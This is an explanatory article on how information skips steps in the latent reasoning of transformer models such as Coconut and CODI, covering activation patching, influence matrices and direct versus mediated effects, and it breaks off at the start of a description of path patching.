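# Detecting and interpreting information that skips steps in the hidden reasoning of transformers

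## Latent steps and the routes by which information can pass them by

In latent reasoning, a language model keeps the intermediate steps of a problem inside itself as vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of writing them out in words. When a model reasons in writing, which is called chain of thought, a person can at least read and check the text, whereas a model that reasons latently produces a few vectors and then an answer. Each round of hidden computation is a latent step, and the vector it produces, which the model passes forward in place of a word, is a latent state.

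In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, a late latent step can use what an early step wrote even if nothing in between used it. The steps therefore don't have to form a chain in which each one supplies the next and the last supplies the answer. Because their order doesn't establish which step fed which, anyone who wants to know how the model reached its answer has to find that out separately. Research on this is new, and most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from small models, ranging from GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) to models of about 4 billion parameters.

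### What a transformer moves around, and how

A transformer splits its input into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the token at each position into a vector, called the embedding, and updates that vector through a stack of layers (twelve in the smallest GPT-2). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately.

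Each part of a layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing and is just the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Information therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, so layer 9 can read what layer 3 wrote without any processing by layers 4 to 8. If $W_O^{3}$ is the matrix through which layer 3 writes and $W_I^{9}$ the matrix through which layer 9 reads, the product $W_I^{9}W_O^{3}$ acts as a "virtual weight" that connects the two layers directly.

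Elhage and colleagues developed this view on toy attention-only transformers with at most two layers, and they treated the normalisation in real models as little more than a rescaling. They also saw hints that some components clear space in the stream, which is crowded because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. So information persists in the stream by default, but a given piece of it may still be erased.

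Attention works through several heads that run side by side. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value at position $j$. The keys determine where the information comes from, and the values are the information itself. Because later tokens never alter earlier positions, a model can store the keys and values it has already computed in a key–value cache and reuse them.

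An attention head in layer 7 reads only the keys and values that layer 7 computed at earlier positions from the residual stream after layer 6. Attention can therefore carry information to later positions but not to lower layers. Something that first appears in layer 11 at one position can't reach layer 2 at a later position by this route.

### Coconut and CODI

In ordinary text generation, the model converts the last layer's vector at the current position into probabilities over tokens, picks a token, and feeds that token's embedding in at the next position. Late results do get back to the first layer this way, but only squeezed into a single token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed the squeeze. In their design, Coconut, the last layer's vector becomes the next input embedding directly. A special marker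 after the question opens the latent mode and another closes it, after which the model produces words again. With latent states $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the row of inputs just before the closing marker is

$$[\,e(x_1), \dots, e(x_n),\ h_1,\ h_2, \dots, h_T\,]$$

where $e(x_1)$ to $e(x_n)$ are the embeddings of the question and the opening marker. State $h_1$ comes out of the last layer at the opening marker and enters at the first latent position; the top of that position yields $h_2$, which enters at the second, and so on.

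Training begins with ordinary written reasoning. At stage $k$, latent states replace the first $k$ written steps, with a fixed number of states for each step. Hao and colleagues score the model only on the remaining text, so a latent state only has to help predict that text and need not restate the written step it replaced. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-2 with six latent states reached 34.1% accuracy, compared with 16.5% when trained to answer immediately and 42.9% with written reasoning.

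*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feedback, with a small two-layer network between steps, but changes the training. The same model serves as teacher and student. The teacher reads the question and a correct written solution, while the student reads only the question and runs through six latent states. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and training pushes the student's internal vectors at that colon towards the teacher's in every layer by penalising the absolute difference between them. The method is based on the idea that a written solution shifts the internal state at the colon in a way that can be copied without the text. It worked well on GPT-2, scoring 43.7% on GSM8K against 44.1% for written reasoning, but the gap was wider on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at 55.6% against 61.6%.

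The supervision acts on the position just before the answer and doesn't determine how the six latent states divide the work, or whether all of them do any. Shen and colleagues addressed a related problem on the teacher's side. The teacher might copy the result of the last written step straight to the answer position, and the vector at the colon would then hold a copied number with little of the reasoning behind it. To prevent this, they removed that step from the teacher's solutions.

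Looped models, another kind of latent reasoner, run the same block of layers several times, and each pass takes the previous pass's output state as its input. They leave fewer routes for information to skip a step, because a later pass receives only the current state.

### Overwriting an activation

Much of the evidence on skipped steps comes from changing a model's internal vectors, or activations, because reading a vector doesn't reveal whether the model uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the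 output shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt named. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the patch leaves that information unchanged, whereas ablation, which overwrites the activation with zeros, removes everything it carries.

The same operation applies to latent steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) overwrite one of the six states of a Coconut or CODI model, let the model recompute all the later ones, and observe the effect on the answer. They mostly overwrite with zeros, which they concede may push the model into conditions that never occur in normal use. A plain overwrite also spreads to everything downstream by every available route, so on its own it can't show which route mattered. Path patching addresses this by confining a change to one chosen receiver.

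### The routes

In a model with six latent states, the obvious route for information from state 1 is feedback, which enters as the next input and shapes state 2. Information can also take routes that skip steps.

Information can stay in the residual stream at a single position, where an early layer writes it and a much later layer reads it. It bypasses the layers in between because none of them has to do anything to pass it on.

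Attention can fetch information about state 1 from an earlier latent position. State 1 enters at the first latent position, where every layer stores keys and values in the cache that may depend on it. When the model computes state 6, four positions later, its attention heads can read those keys and values directly. *CoLT* (2026), which describes a latent-reasoning method for models that handle both images and text, states that later latent thoughts and the final answer can attend to all earlier latent thoughts through standard self-attention. Cached keys and values can also hold enough information to be a useful training target. *KaVa* (2025) describes a latent-reasoning student that learns to match, at each layer and step, a compressed version of the keys and values that a teacher builds up from a written solution.

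The answer position can also use attention to read information directly from the prompt, bypassing every latent step, because the question stays in the cache throughout. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) found a clear case of this in a three-layer CODI model trained on modular arithmetic. The model must combine the first two of three numbers into an intermediate value, then combine that value with the third. When Liang and Pan corrupted the third number, restoring the correct activations at the latent positions recovered no accuracy, but restoring them at the answer position after the second layer brought accuracy back to 100%. The third number had therefore gone straight from prompt to answer. The answer position fetched the intermediate value by the other attention route, mainly from latent positions 1 to 4.

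Information that passes through several steps without being used can look as if it skipped them. Because layers add to the stream without replacing it, a number written into state 1 might stay in states 2 through 5 and be used only at state 6. This is still a chain and not a skip, because the number was present in every state along the way, and overwriting state 3 would destroy that copy.

### What counts as a skip

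To keep such cases apart, write the dependence out. For both designs, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a general formula that amounts to

$$h_t = F(x,\ h_1,\ h_2, \dots, h_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $F$ is a run of the transformer. Li and colleagues start from the same form, with a term added for randomness. A strict chain would be the special case $h_t = F(h_{t-1})$.

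A skip link runs from state $s$ to a later, non-adjacent state $t$ if changing $h_s$ still changes $h_t$ when the experimenter holds the prompt and all the states in between at their original values. The idle chain fails this test because states 2 to 5 carry the number, so it can't change while they are held fixed. A fetch from the cache can pass the test, because holding $h_2$ fixed controls the input at the second latent position but doesn't affect the keys and values at the first, which the model computed from $h_1$.

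Whether a transfer of information counts as a skip depends on what one chooses as nodes. Suppose state 1 enters at the first latent position, layer 4 computes a useful value there, and a layer-5 head reads that value while the model is computing state 6. This transfer skips four states if the nodes are latent states, but it is an ordinary step from layer 4 to layer 5 if the nodes are layers. Conversely, a value that layer 2 writes and layer 9 reads at the same position skips six layers, but if the nodes are states, it is part of the normal link from one state to the next.

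A direct link between latent states may still pass through the positions between them. For example, a layer-3 head at the third latent position could read information from the first, and a layer-6 head at the fifth could then read it from the third. The information passes through the third position without reaching the top layer, which outputs the next latent state. This is a skip if the nodes are latent states, but not if a node includes everything that happens at a position. The claim that "the model skipped step 3" is therefore incomplete without a definition of step 3. From here on, the nodes are latent states unless otherwise stated.

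### Counting the routes

Six states have 15 possible forward links, of which 5 join neighbours and 10 skip at least one state. A route from state 1 to state 6 can pass through or skip each of the four states in between, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible routes.

| States visited between 1 and 6 | Number of routes | Example | Layers passed through, in a 12-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 → 6 | 12 |
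| 1 | 4 | 1 → 4 → 6 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 → 2 → 5 → 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 5 → 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 | 60 |

Only one of the sixteen routes passes through every state. The number of routes doubles with each additional state. If the prompt and the answer are the endpoints, six states lie between them, which gives 64 routes, including one that bypasses latent reasoning.

The last column follows from the restriction on attention. Information moving through the cache never goes back down the stack, so a single link allows at most one pass through the twelve layers, however long the jump. Only the feedback returns a result to the bottom for another pass. A jump from step 1 to step 6 can therefore deliver an existing value or process it somewhat further, but it can't replace a calculation that needs sixty layers in sequence. Skip links should be good for carrying operands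 and finished intermediate results and poor for long serial work, though this is an inference from the architecture, and a trained model may divide the work differently.

### Permitted links and used links

Jumps are therefore to be expected in a latent reasoning model. The architecture permits all 15 links, plus a link from the prompt to each state and to the answer, and neither Coconut's training nor CODI's penalises the model for using them. A model that had all these links available but passed information only from each step to the next would need explaining. Written reasoning has the same freedom, since a late token can attend to any earlier one.

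Whether a trained model uses a given link has to be tested. A head may put almost no weight on an earlier position, or fetch something from it that has no effect on the output. Hao and colleagues trained a variant of Coconut that replaces each fed-back state with a learned filler token, so information can pass between positions only by attention. On GSM8K the variant scored 24.1%, compared with 34.1% for Coconut and 16.5% for answering immediately. On ProsQA, a logic task about finding a path through a graph of made-up concepts, it scored 96.6%, about the same as Coconut's 97.0%. ProsQA therefore doesn't require the feedback, but Coconut may still use it there, since the variant is a separately trained model.

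Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut more directly by deleting a trained model's latent states at the point where it answers. Accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA and from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. Without the latent states, the information behind the model's correct answers on ProsQA, the graph task, had to come through the prompt. The intact model may still have used its latent states on this task. As Aswal and colleagues point out, language models often have several circuits that compute the same thing, and the one that operates after a deletion may differ from the one that operated before.

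## Measuring how much each step influences later ones

Aswal and colleagues deleted all the latent states at once, which tests whether a model needs them as a group. To find out which state affects which, an experimenter has to change them one at a time and measure the effect at several later points, not just on the final answer. Li and colleagues did this for Coconut and CODI. They concluded that skip connections dominate latent reasoning, whereas written reasoning stays close to a chain. The study appeared in February 2026 and later at ICML, where their lay summary described information that "can jump across steps". A later revision rewords the abstract but makes the same claims.

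### Building the influence matrix

The procedure starts by choosing nodes. For the latent models, these are the six latent states, $h_1$ to $h_6$. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained models to reason in writing. They split each written solution into at most six steps and represented each step by the last layer's vector at its final token.

They then run a model twice on the same problem. One run is ordinary. In the other, they overwrite a single state, $h_t$, usually with zeros, and let the model recompute the later states.

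In both runs they stop the latent phase early, after step $s$, and give the model the phrase that introduced answers in training ("The answer is" for CODI, a row of hash signs for Coconut). They then feed it the correct answer one token at a time, whatever it predicts, and at each token they record its probability for every possible next token. This technique, called teacher forcing, keeps the text the same in both runs, so any difference in the probabilities comes from the overwrite.

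A measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns the difference between two sets of probabilities into one number. If $P$ is the distribution in the ordinary run and $Q$ the distribution after the overwrite, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows as $Q$ takes probability away from the tokens that $P$ favoured. Suppose the ordinary run gives the correct token 80% and a single alternative 20%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.026 if the overwrite lowers the 80% to 70%, 0.33 if it lowers it to 40%, and about 5 if it lowers it to 0.1%.

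Li and colleagues average this number over the $L$ tokens of the correct answer and then over the $N$ test problems:

$$W_{t,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)}\right)$$

Here $p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}$ is the model's prediction for answer token $\ell$ of problem $i$, read out after step $s$ in the ordinary run, and $p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)}$ is the same prediction in the run with step $t$ overwritten. The influence matrix has one entry for each pair with $t < s$, so six steps give fifteen entries.

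Because KL divergence has no upper limit, a few problems can dominate an entry. In the example above, the problem where the probability fell to 0.1% adds nearly 200 times as much to the average as the one where it fell to 70%. A large entry may therefore reflect a moderate effect on many problems or a very large effect on a few.

$W_{1,5}$ measures how much changing state 1 changes the answer the model would give if it stopped after step 5, not how far state 5 itself moves. The two can differ because a transformer that answers after step 5 can normally still attend to the keys and values at the first latent position. If the early readout keeps that access, overwriting state 1 could change the answer while leaving state 5 unchanged. The matrix also records total effects, so $W_{1,5}$ includes any influence that passes through states 2, 3 and 4.

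### Locality and span

Some models react more strongly to overwriting than others, so Li and colleagues divide every entry by the sum of all entries. Writing $\bar W_{t,s}$ for the result, which adds up to one, they define

$$\text{Locality} = \sum_{s-t\,=\,1} \bar W_{t,s} \qquad\qquad \text{Span} = \sum_{t<s} (s-t)\,\bar W_{t,s}$$

Locality is the share of all influence that falls on the next step. The general definition counts links up to a chosen length, which is set to one here. Span is the average length of a link, weighted by influence. If each step influenced only the next one, locality and span would both equal 1. Early-out is the share of influence that starts at steps 1 and 2, and late-in is the share that arrives at steps 5 and 6.

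Neither locality nor span means much without a baseline. Suppose every step influenced every later step equally. Of the fifteen pairs among six steps, five are neighbours, so locality would be 5/15, or 0.33, and span would be 35/15, or 2.33. Two-thirds of the influence would then lie on links that skip at least one step, in a matrix with no structure at all. For $n$ steps the same baseline gives a locality of $2/n$ and a span of $(n+1)/3$:

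| Steps | Pairs | Neighbouring pairs | Locality if influence is equal | Span if influence is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

Another reasonable baseline for "no structure" gives each of the first five steps the same total influence, spread evenly over the steps after it, instead of making all entries equal. Locality would then be 0.46 and span 2.0, because all of step 5's influence falls on step 6. A measured locality of 0.4 would be above the equal-entries baseline but below this one.

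### Why a drawing of the matrix can mislead

Fifteen numbers are hard to take in at a glance, so Li and colleagues also draw each matrix as a graph. They drop every link weaker than a tenth of the strongest one and then keep only the strongest outgoing link of each step. A made-up matrix for four steps shows what this can do:

| Overwritten step | Read out after step 2 | Read out after step 3 | Read out after step 4 |
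|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | – | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.19 |

The entries already add up to 1. The locality is the sum of the three links between neighbouring steps, 0.18 + 0.15 + 0.19 = 0.52. The two links of length two sum to 0.28 and the one link of length three is 0.20, so the span is 0.52 + 2 × 0.28 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.68. Both values are close to those for four steps with equal influence on every link (0.50 and 1.67).

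However, the drawing shows only the link to step 4 from step 1, because 0.20 is greater than 0.18, and from step 2, because 0.16 is greater than 0.15. Both steps therefore appear to jump straight to the end. The drawing omits the links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, although together they carry a third of all the influence.

Small changes in the matrix entries can change the drawing substantially. If the entry from 1 to 2 were 0.21 instead of 0.18, and the entry from 2 to 3 were 0.17 instead of 0.15, the drawing would show a perfect chain, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, but locality would rise only from 0.52 to 0.54. Two drawings may therefore differ because of differences between entries that are well within the experiment's noise. Li and colleagues introduce the drawings as a compact way to compare models. They compute their statistics on the full matrices, which they print in an appendix so readers can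 check the drawings against them.

### What to put in place of a state

The matrix also depends on what the experimenter writes over the chosen state. Li and colleagues compare six operators:

| Replacement for $h_t$ | What stays in place |
|---|---|
| A vector of zeros | Nothing |
| The average of all latent states | What latent states have in common |
| The average of the states at step $t$ | What states at this step have in common |
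| The original state plus random noise | The original content, blurred |
| The overall average plus random noise | What latent states have in common, blurred |
| The average at step $t$ plus random noise | What states at this step have in common, blurred |

Replacing a state with the average at step $t$ removes only what is specific to the current problem, and the result still resembles a typical state for that step. If the answer changes, the original state probably carried information about that problem. Replacing the state with zeros also removes whatever all states at that step share, such as a component that marks the position in the sequence. The answer might then change because the model received an input unlike any in its training, even if the original state held nothing useful about the problem.

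Li and colleagues chose zeros because the operation gives the same result every time, has no noise level to tune, and works on any model without first having to estimate averages. As a check, they ran all six operators on the CODI version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and counted how often the final answer changed. The strong operators produced similar patterns across the six steps, while the weaker or noisier ones mostly changed fewer answers without altering the pattern.

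This is some reassurance, but only for that one measure on one model. The check didn't cover the influence matrix, so we don't know whether locality and span would be the same with averages instead of zeros. All six operators use zeros, averages or noise. None inserts the state from a different problem, which would at least be a vector the model really produces.

Setting a latent state to zero may not be the same intervention in every model. GPT-2 adds a position vector to the input of its first layer, so a zeroed latent state still carries its position. Llama and the more recent Qwen models encode position inside the attention heads instead, so the first layer receives only zeros at that position. This is a reason for caution when comparing effect sizes between models, even after dividing by the total, which only removes differences in overall scale.

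### Which steps the final answer depends on

Li and colleagues studied GPT-2, the Llama model and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They used the published CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama for GSM8K and trained the remaining models themselves. They tested on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K and on 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. One question asks what GPS services have replaced, and the correct option is "atlas".

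Before looking at links between steps, they measured how much each state matters to the final answer. The flip rate of step $t$ is the share of problems for which zeroing $h_t$ changes that answer:

$$\text{Flip}(t) = \frac{\text{number of problems whose final answer changes}}{N}$$

On GSM8K, the flip rates of several models reached 0.1 to 0.2 or higher. At a rate of 0.2, overwriting one state changes about 264 of the 1,319 answers. On CommonsenseQA, flip rates mostly stayed below 0.1. The rate varied by step and, in several settings, peaked in the middle of the sequence. Coconut models generally changed their answers more often than CODI models built on the same base model, especially on GSM8K. Stronger base models changed their answers less often, but their rates still varied by step.

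Li and colleagues take the gap between the two tests as a sign that arithmetic relies more on latent computation. This is plausible and fits the large drop that Aswal and colleagues saw on GSM8K when they deleted Coconut's latent states. But the answer format probably accounts for part of the gap. CommonsenseQA has only five options, so a disturbed model can easily pick the same one, whereas a numerical answer counts as changed if a single digit differs. The flip rate also counts changes to answers that were already wrong. GPT-2 gets more than half of GSM8K wrong in either design, and a wrong number that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives is easy to change. This could also explain some of the difference between weak and strong models. Differences in training could too, since Coconut on GPT-2 went through 25 rounds of written reasoning and 25 of latent reasoning on GSM8K,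 compared with 5 and 10 for the larger models.

The flip rate may also understate how much a state matters. If states 2 and 3 both hold a copy of an intermediate result, zeroing either one leaves the other available, and the answer may stay the same in both tests. Li and colleagues overwrote only one state at a time, so we can't tell from their data whether one state can substitute for another.

### When the answer becomes readable

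In another test, Li and colleagues stopped the model after each step, without changing the states, to see whether it already produced the correct answer. They then plotted the share of problems that the model first answered correctly at step $k$ or earlier. On CommonsenseQA this share rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K it often kept rising, in several settings up to the sixth step. The curves for stronger base models tended to start higher and level off sooner, while the shape of the curves depended little on whether the model was a Coconut or a CODI model.

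These curves can never fall, because a problem that a model gets right after step 2 stays in the count even if the model gets it wrong after step 3. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses also raise them. A model that picked one of five options at random at every step would be right at least once in six tries on 74% of questions ($1 - 0.8^6$). A real model's steps aren't independent guesses, so luck surely adds less than this, but the early rise on CommonsenseQA is still weaker evidence than it looks. Numerical answers are much harder to guess, so the late gains on GSM8K are more informative.

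The late gains also affect how to read the influence matrix. If a model hasn't worked out anything about the answer by step 2, its probabilities at that point are spread out, and overwriting state 1 can change them only a little. By step 6 the model may be confident, and the same overwrite can change its probabilities far more. This difference alone would increase the measured influence on readouts after the last steps, raising both late-in and span on GSM8K, whatever route the information took.

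### How far influence reaches in latent and written reasoning

On GSM8K, the models that reason in writing all had a locality of at least 0.6 and a low span. In their drawings, nearly every step pointed to the next, regardless of the base model. The latent models were much less local, had longer spans, and put far more of their influence on readouts after steps 5 and 6. Most of the arrows in their drawings skipped steps.

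The two latent designs also differed. In Coconut, early steps often influenced the last step directly. CODI's steps didn't form a simple chain either, but direct links from the early steps to the last were less dominant, and the pattern varied more with the base model. Li and colleagues conclude that the six steps have different functions and that information travels between them through a few long-range links.

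The finding that zeroing an early latent state has effects still visible several steps later seems fairly safe, since it doesn't rely on the drawings or on the comparison with written reasoning. It is less certain whether this shows long links between latent states, because the answer position may read early states directly. If it does, zeroing state 1 should do similar damage after steps 2, 4 and 6, and the first row of the matrix would be roughly flat. When every row is flat and equally strong, influence is equal throughout the matrix and the locality is 0.33. A low locality could therefore arise in a model whose steps contribute to the answer separately and pass little to one another.

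### Is the comparison with written reasoning fair?

The contrast with written reasoning depends on treating hidden and written steps as equivalent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. The argument below is inferred from how transformers work and from the design of the experiment; Li and colleagues did not test it.

A latent state is the entire input at the next latent position, so zeroing it removes everything the feedback would have delivered there and also disturbs the keys and values at that position. A written step is spread over many tokens. For example, one solution in the GSM8K training data begins with 600\*30/100=180, and each number and symbol in it has its own keys and values in every layer. If we overwrite the vector at the last token of this step, later tokens can still attend to the others.

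The choice of layer makes the difference larger. In written reasoning, the last layer's output is used only to choose the next token, because attention can't carry it to later positions. Unless the implementation also changes something else at that position, overwriting this output can affect later steps only by changing the next token. This would mainly disrupt the start of the following step, and the model might then recover. Such an experiment could produce something close to a chain even if later written steps drew heavily on much earlier ones.

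Dividing by the total then removes information about how strong the effect was. If zeroing the last token of a written step barely changed the answer, the matrix would contain very small numbers, but locality depends only on their proportions and could still be 0.6 or more.

Written solutions also differ in length. The one that begins with 600\*30/100=180 has three steps, and when a solution has fewer than six, Li and colleagues treat the remaining nodes as absent. Equal influence among three steps gives a locality of 0.67. The effect on the averaged matrix depends on whether missing links are counted as zero or left out. Suppose a third of the solutions had two steps, a third had three and a third had four. Equal influence everywhere would then give a locality of 0.6 if missing links counted as zero, or 0.5 if they were left out. The real data also include longer solutions, which lower these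 figures, but 0.33 is probably too low a baseline for written reasoning.

The contrast could still be real. Written steps put their results into words that the next step can use, so most dependencies could plausibly be short. A fairer test would compare latent reasoning with written solutions of exactly six steps and overwrite every token of a step in every layer. It would also need matched controls to separate the effect of latent feedback from other differences in training. The 0.6 figure is weak evidence that written reasoning is more chain-like. The difference between Coconut and CODI is easier to interpret because the same type of intervention applies to both.

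### Early preference and late commitment

A long-range effect on the answer could mean that an early step supplied a number that a later step needed, or that the model developed a bias towards one answer early on and kept it. Li and colleagues investigated this with StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal would. They sampled several runs per question and kept only the questions that produced both yes and no answers. GSM8K was unsuitable because sampled runs give many different numbers, and too few problems split cleanly between two answers.

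At each step they estimated the probabilities of yes and no and took the smaller of the two as a score for how far both answers were still in play:

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\ p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

The score is 0.5 when the two answers are level and close to 0 when one dominates. With teacher forcing, it was low at every step, which suggests the model's output favoured one answer almost from the start. With a probe, which estimates the answer from the latent state, the score was much higher and fell clearly only at the last step. CODI models scored higher than Coconut models with the probe. Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the two methods as early bias in the output and late commitment in the underlying state.

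The early bias is the better supported half. The probe's score is ambiguous, because it is highest when the probe puts yes and no near 50%, which can happen either because both answers are still in play or because the probe can't read the answer yet. The paper's two descriptions of the probe also don't quite match. The main text describes a fixed procedure that converts a state into next-token probabilities, while the appendix describes simple classifiers trained separately for each step to predict which answer a run ended in. Such classifiers raise another problem, because in standard Coconut and CODI the prompt fully determines the latent states. If the sampling affected only the words of the answer, runs from the same prompt would have identical latent states whether they ended in yes or no, and no classifier could tell them apart.

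Li and colleagues note that the long links in the influence matrix are compatible with the model making an early choice and carrying it forward. This may well be what happens on StrategyQA, but it is less convincing as a full account of GSM8K, where the model solves some problems only when it runs through to step 5 or 6. On those problems, the early readout could not yet recover the correct answer from whatever the first states passed on.

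## Telling a direct link from a chain of steps

When Li and colleagues overwrite a latent state, the model recomputes every state after it, so the change can reach a later readout by any route. A large entry for two distant steps may therefore come from either a skip link or a change that passed through every step in turn and grew on the way.

### How a chain can look like a jump

Suppose that each latent state is a single number and that each is twice the one before:

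$$h_2 = 2h_1, \qquad h_3 = 2h_2, \qquad h_4 = 2h_3$$

This is a strict chain, since no state depends on anything except its neighbour. If we raise $h_1$ by 1 and let the rest follow, $h_2$ rises by 2, $h_3$ by 4 and $h_4$ by 8. The same exercise for the other steps gives a small influence matrix:

| Step raised by 1 | Change at step 2 | Change at step 3 | Change at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
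| 2 | – | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | 2 |

A drawing that keeps only each step's strongest outgoing link would show three arrows, all ending at step 4. The arrows from steps 1 and 2 would look like jumps, although neither link exists. The summary statistics are also misleading, because they make a perfect chain look less chain-like than a matrix with no structure. The chain's locality is 6/22, or 0.27, and its span is 2.09, whereas equal influence among four steps gives 0.50 and 1.67.

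If each state were half the previous one instead of double, the links would be the same but locality would be 0.71 and span 1.35. Both statistics therefore depend on whether a chain amplifies or damps a change, as well as on which links it contains. The problem remains when states are overwritten with zeros. If $h_1$ is 1, the doubling chain runs 1, 2, 4, 8, and zeroing any state sets every later state to zero. Locality is then 0.41 and span 1.82, and all three arrows still end at step 4.

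### How a real link can disappear

The opposite error is also possible. Keep the first two doublings and change only the last state:

$$h_4 = 2h_3 - 8h_1$$

Now there is a strong skip link from step 1 to step 4. Raising $h_1$ by 1 raises $h_3$ by 4, which adds 8 to $h_4$, while the skip link subtracts 8. The two effects cancel, so an experimenter who changed $h_1$ would see no change in $h_4$. The experimenter would see $h_4$ fall by 8 only if they kept $h_2$ and $h_3$ at their old values.

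Exact cancellation needs carefully chosen numbers, but partial cancellation doesn't, and trained transformers do contain parts with opposing effects. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the smallest GPT-2 finishes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". Some attention heads push the output towards "Mary", and two others push it away. Wang and colleagues speculate that the opposing heads help the model hedge and so avoid large errors. If something similar happens between latent steps, an influence matrix will understate some of the links.

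### Total, direct and mediated effects

Write $F_4(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ for the computation that produces state 4 from a given prompt. Let $h_1^*$ be the changed first state, and let $h_2^*$ and $h_3^*$ be the values that the model then computes for the next two states. The effects of the change on state 4 are

$$\text{Total} = F_4(h_1^*, h_2^*, h_3^*) - F_4(h_1, h_2, h_3)$$

$$\text{Direct} = F_4(h_1^*, h_2, h_3) - F_4(h_1, h_2, h_3)$$

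$$\text{Mediated} = F_4(h_1, h_2^*, h_3^*) - F_4(h_1, h_2, h_3)$$

Measuring the direct effect means changing state 1 while holding the states in between at their original values. Measuring the mediated effect means leaving state 1 unchanged and setting the states in between to the values they would have had if state 1 had changed.

| Arrangement | Total | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state doubles the one before | 8 | 0 | 8 |
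| Doubling, with an opposing skip link of −8 | 0 | −8 | 8 |
| A skip link of 5, which the states in between boost by 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The last row is a case that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. Component A may affect component C only through component B, or A may affect C directly while B reads the same signal and strengthens it. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases, because changing either A or B changes the output.

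The direct and mediated effects in this table add up to the total effect because every example is linear. In a transformer they generally don't, since a change at one step can alter how the model responds to a change at another.

A sequence of four steps may not be a strict chain even if step 1 has no direct effect on step 4. The mediated effect includes the routes 1 → 3 → 4, which skips step 2, and 1 → 2 → 4, which skips step 3. To establish a strict chain, an experimenter has to rule out three skip links among four steps, or ten among six steps.

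In a linear system, total effects would be enough to work out the direct ones by subtraction:

$$D_{1,4} = T_{1,4} - T_{1,2}\,D_{2,4} - T_{1,3}\,D_{3,4}$$

Here $T$ is a total effect and $D$ is a direct one. The doubling chain gives $8 - 2 \times 0 - 4 \times 2 = 0$, and the version with the opposing link gives $0 - 2 \times 0 - 4 \times 2 = -8$. This calculation can't be done with the influence matrix, because KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of an effect, and it measures changes in the answer instead of changes in the states. The calculation also assumes a linear system, and transformers aren't linear.

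### What the influence matrix leaves open

Li and colleagues describe early steps as shaping later ones "without requiring strong adjacent mediation at every intermediate step". This is a claim about mediated effects, but their matrix contains only total effects. The matrix does support the claim that changing an early state alters the answer the model would give several steps later.

A large $W_{1,4}$ has at least three possible explanations. The change may have passed through states 2 and 3. It may have reached state 4 by a skip link, through an attention head that read information from the first latent position. Or the answer tokens may have attended directly to the first latent position.

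Two further tests would help to tell a direct link from a chain of steps. In the first, the experimenter changes $h_1$, holds fixed everything at steps 2 and 3 that later steps can read, and checks whether $h_4$ changes. If it does, the experimenter puts the new $h_4$ into an otherwise ordinary run and checks whether the answer changes. In the second, the experimenter changes only what the first latent position stores, holds fixed what the other latent positions store, and lets only the answer tokens recompute. This measures the direct link from step 1 to the answer.

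### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out which attention heads affect GPT-2's output directly and which work through other heads. They pair each sentence with a copy that has three unrelated random names, so the grammar stays the same but nothing indicates which name should come next. To test the link from one head, the sender, to some receiver further on, they go through five stages:

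1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
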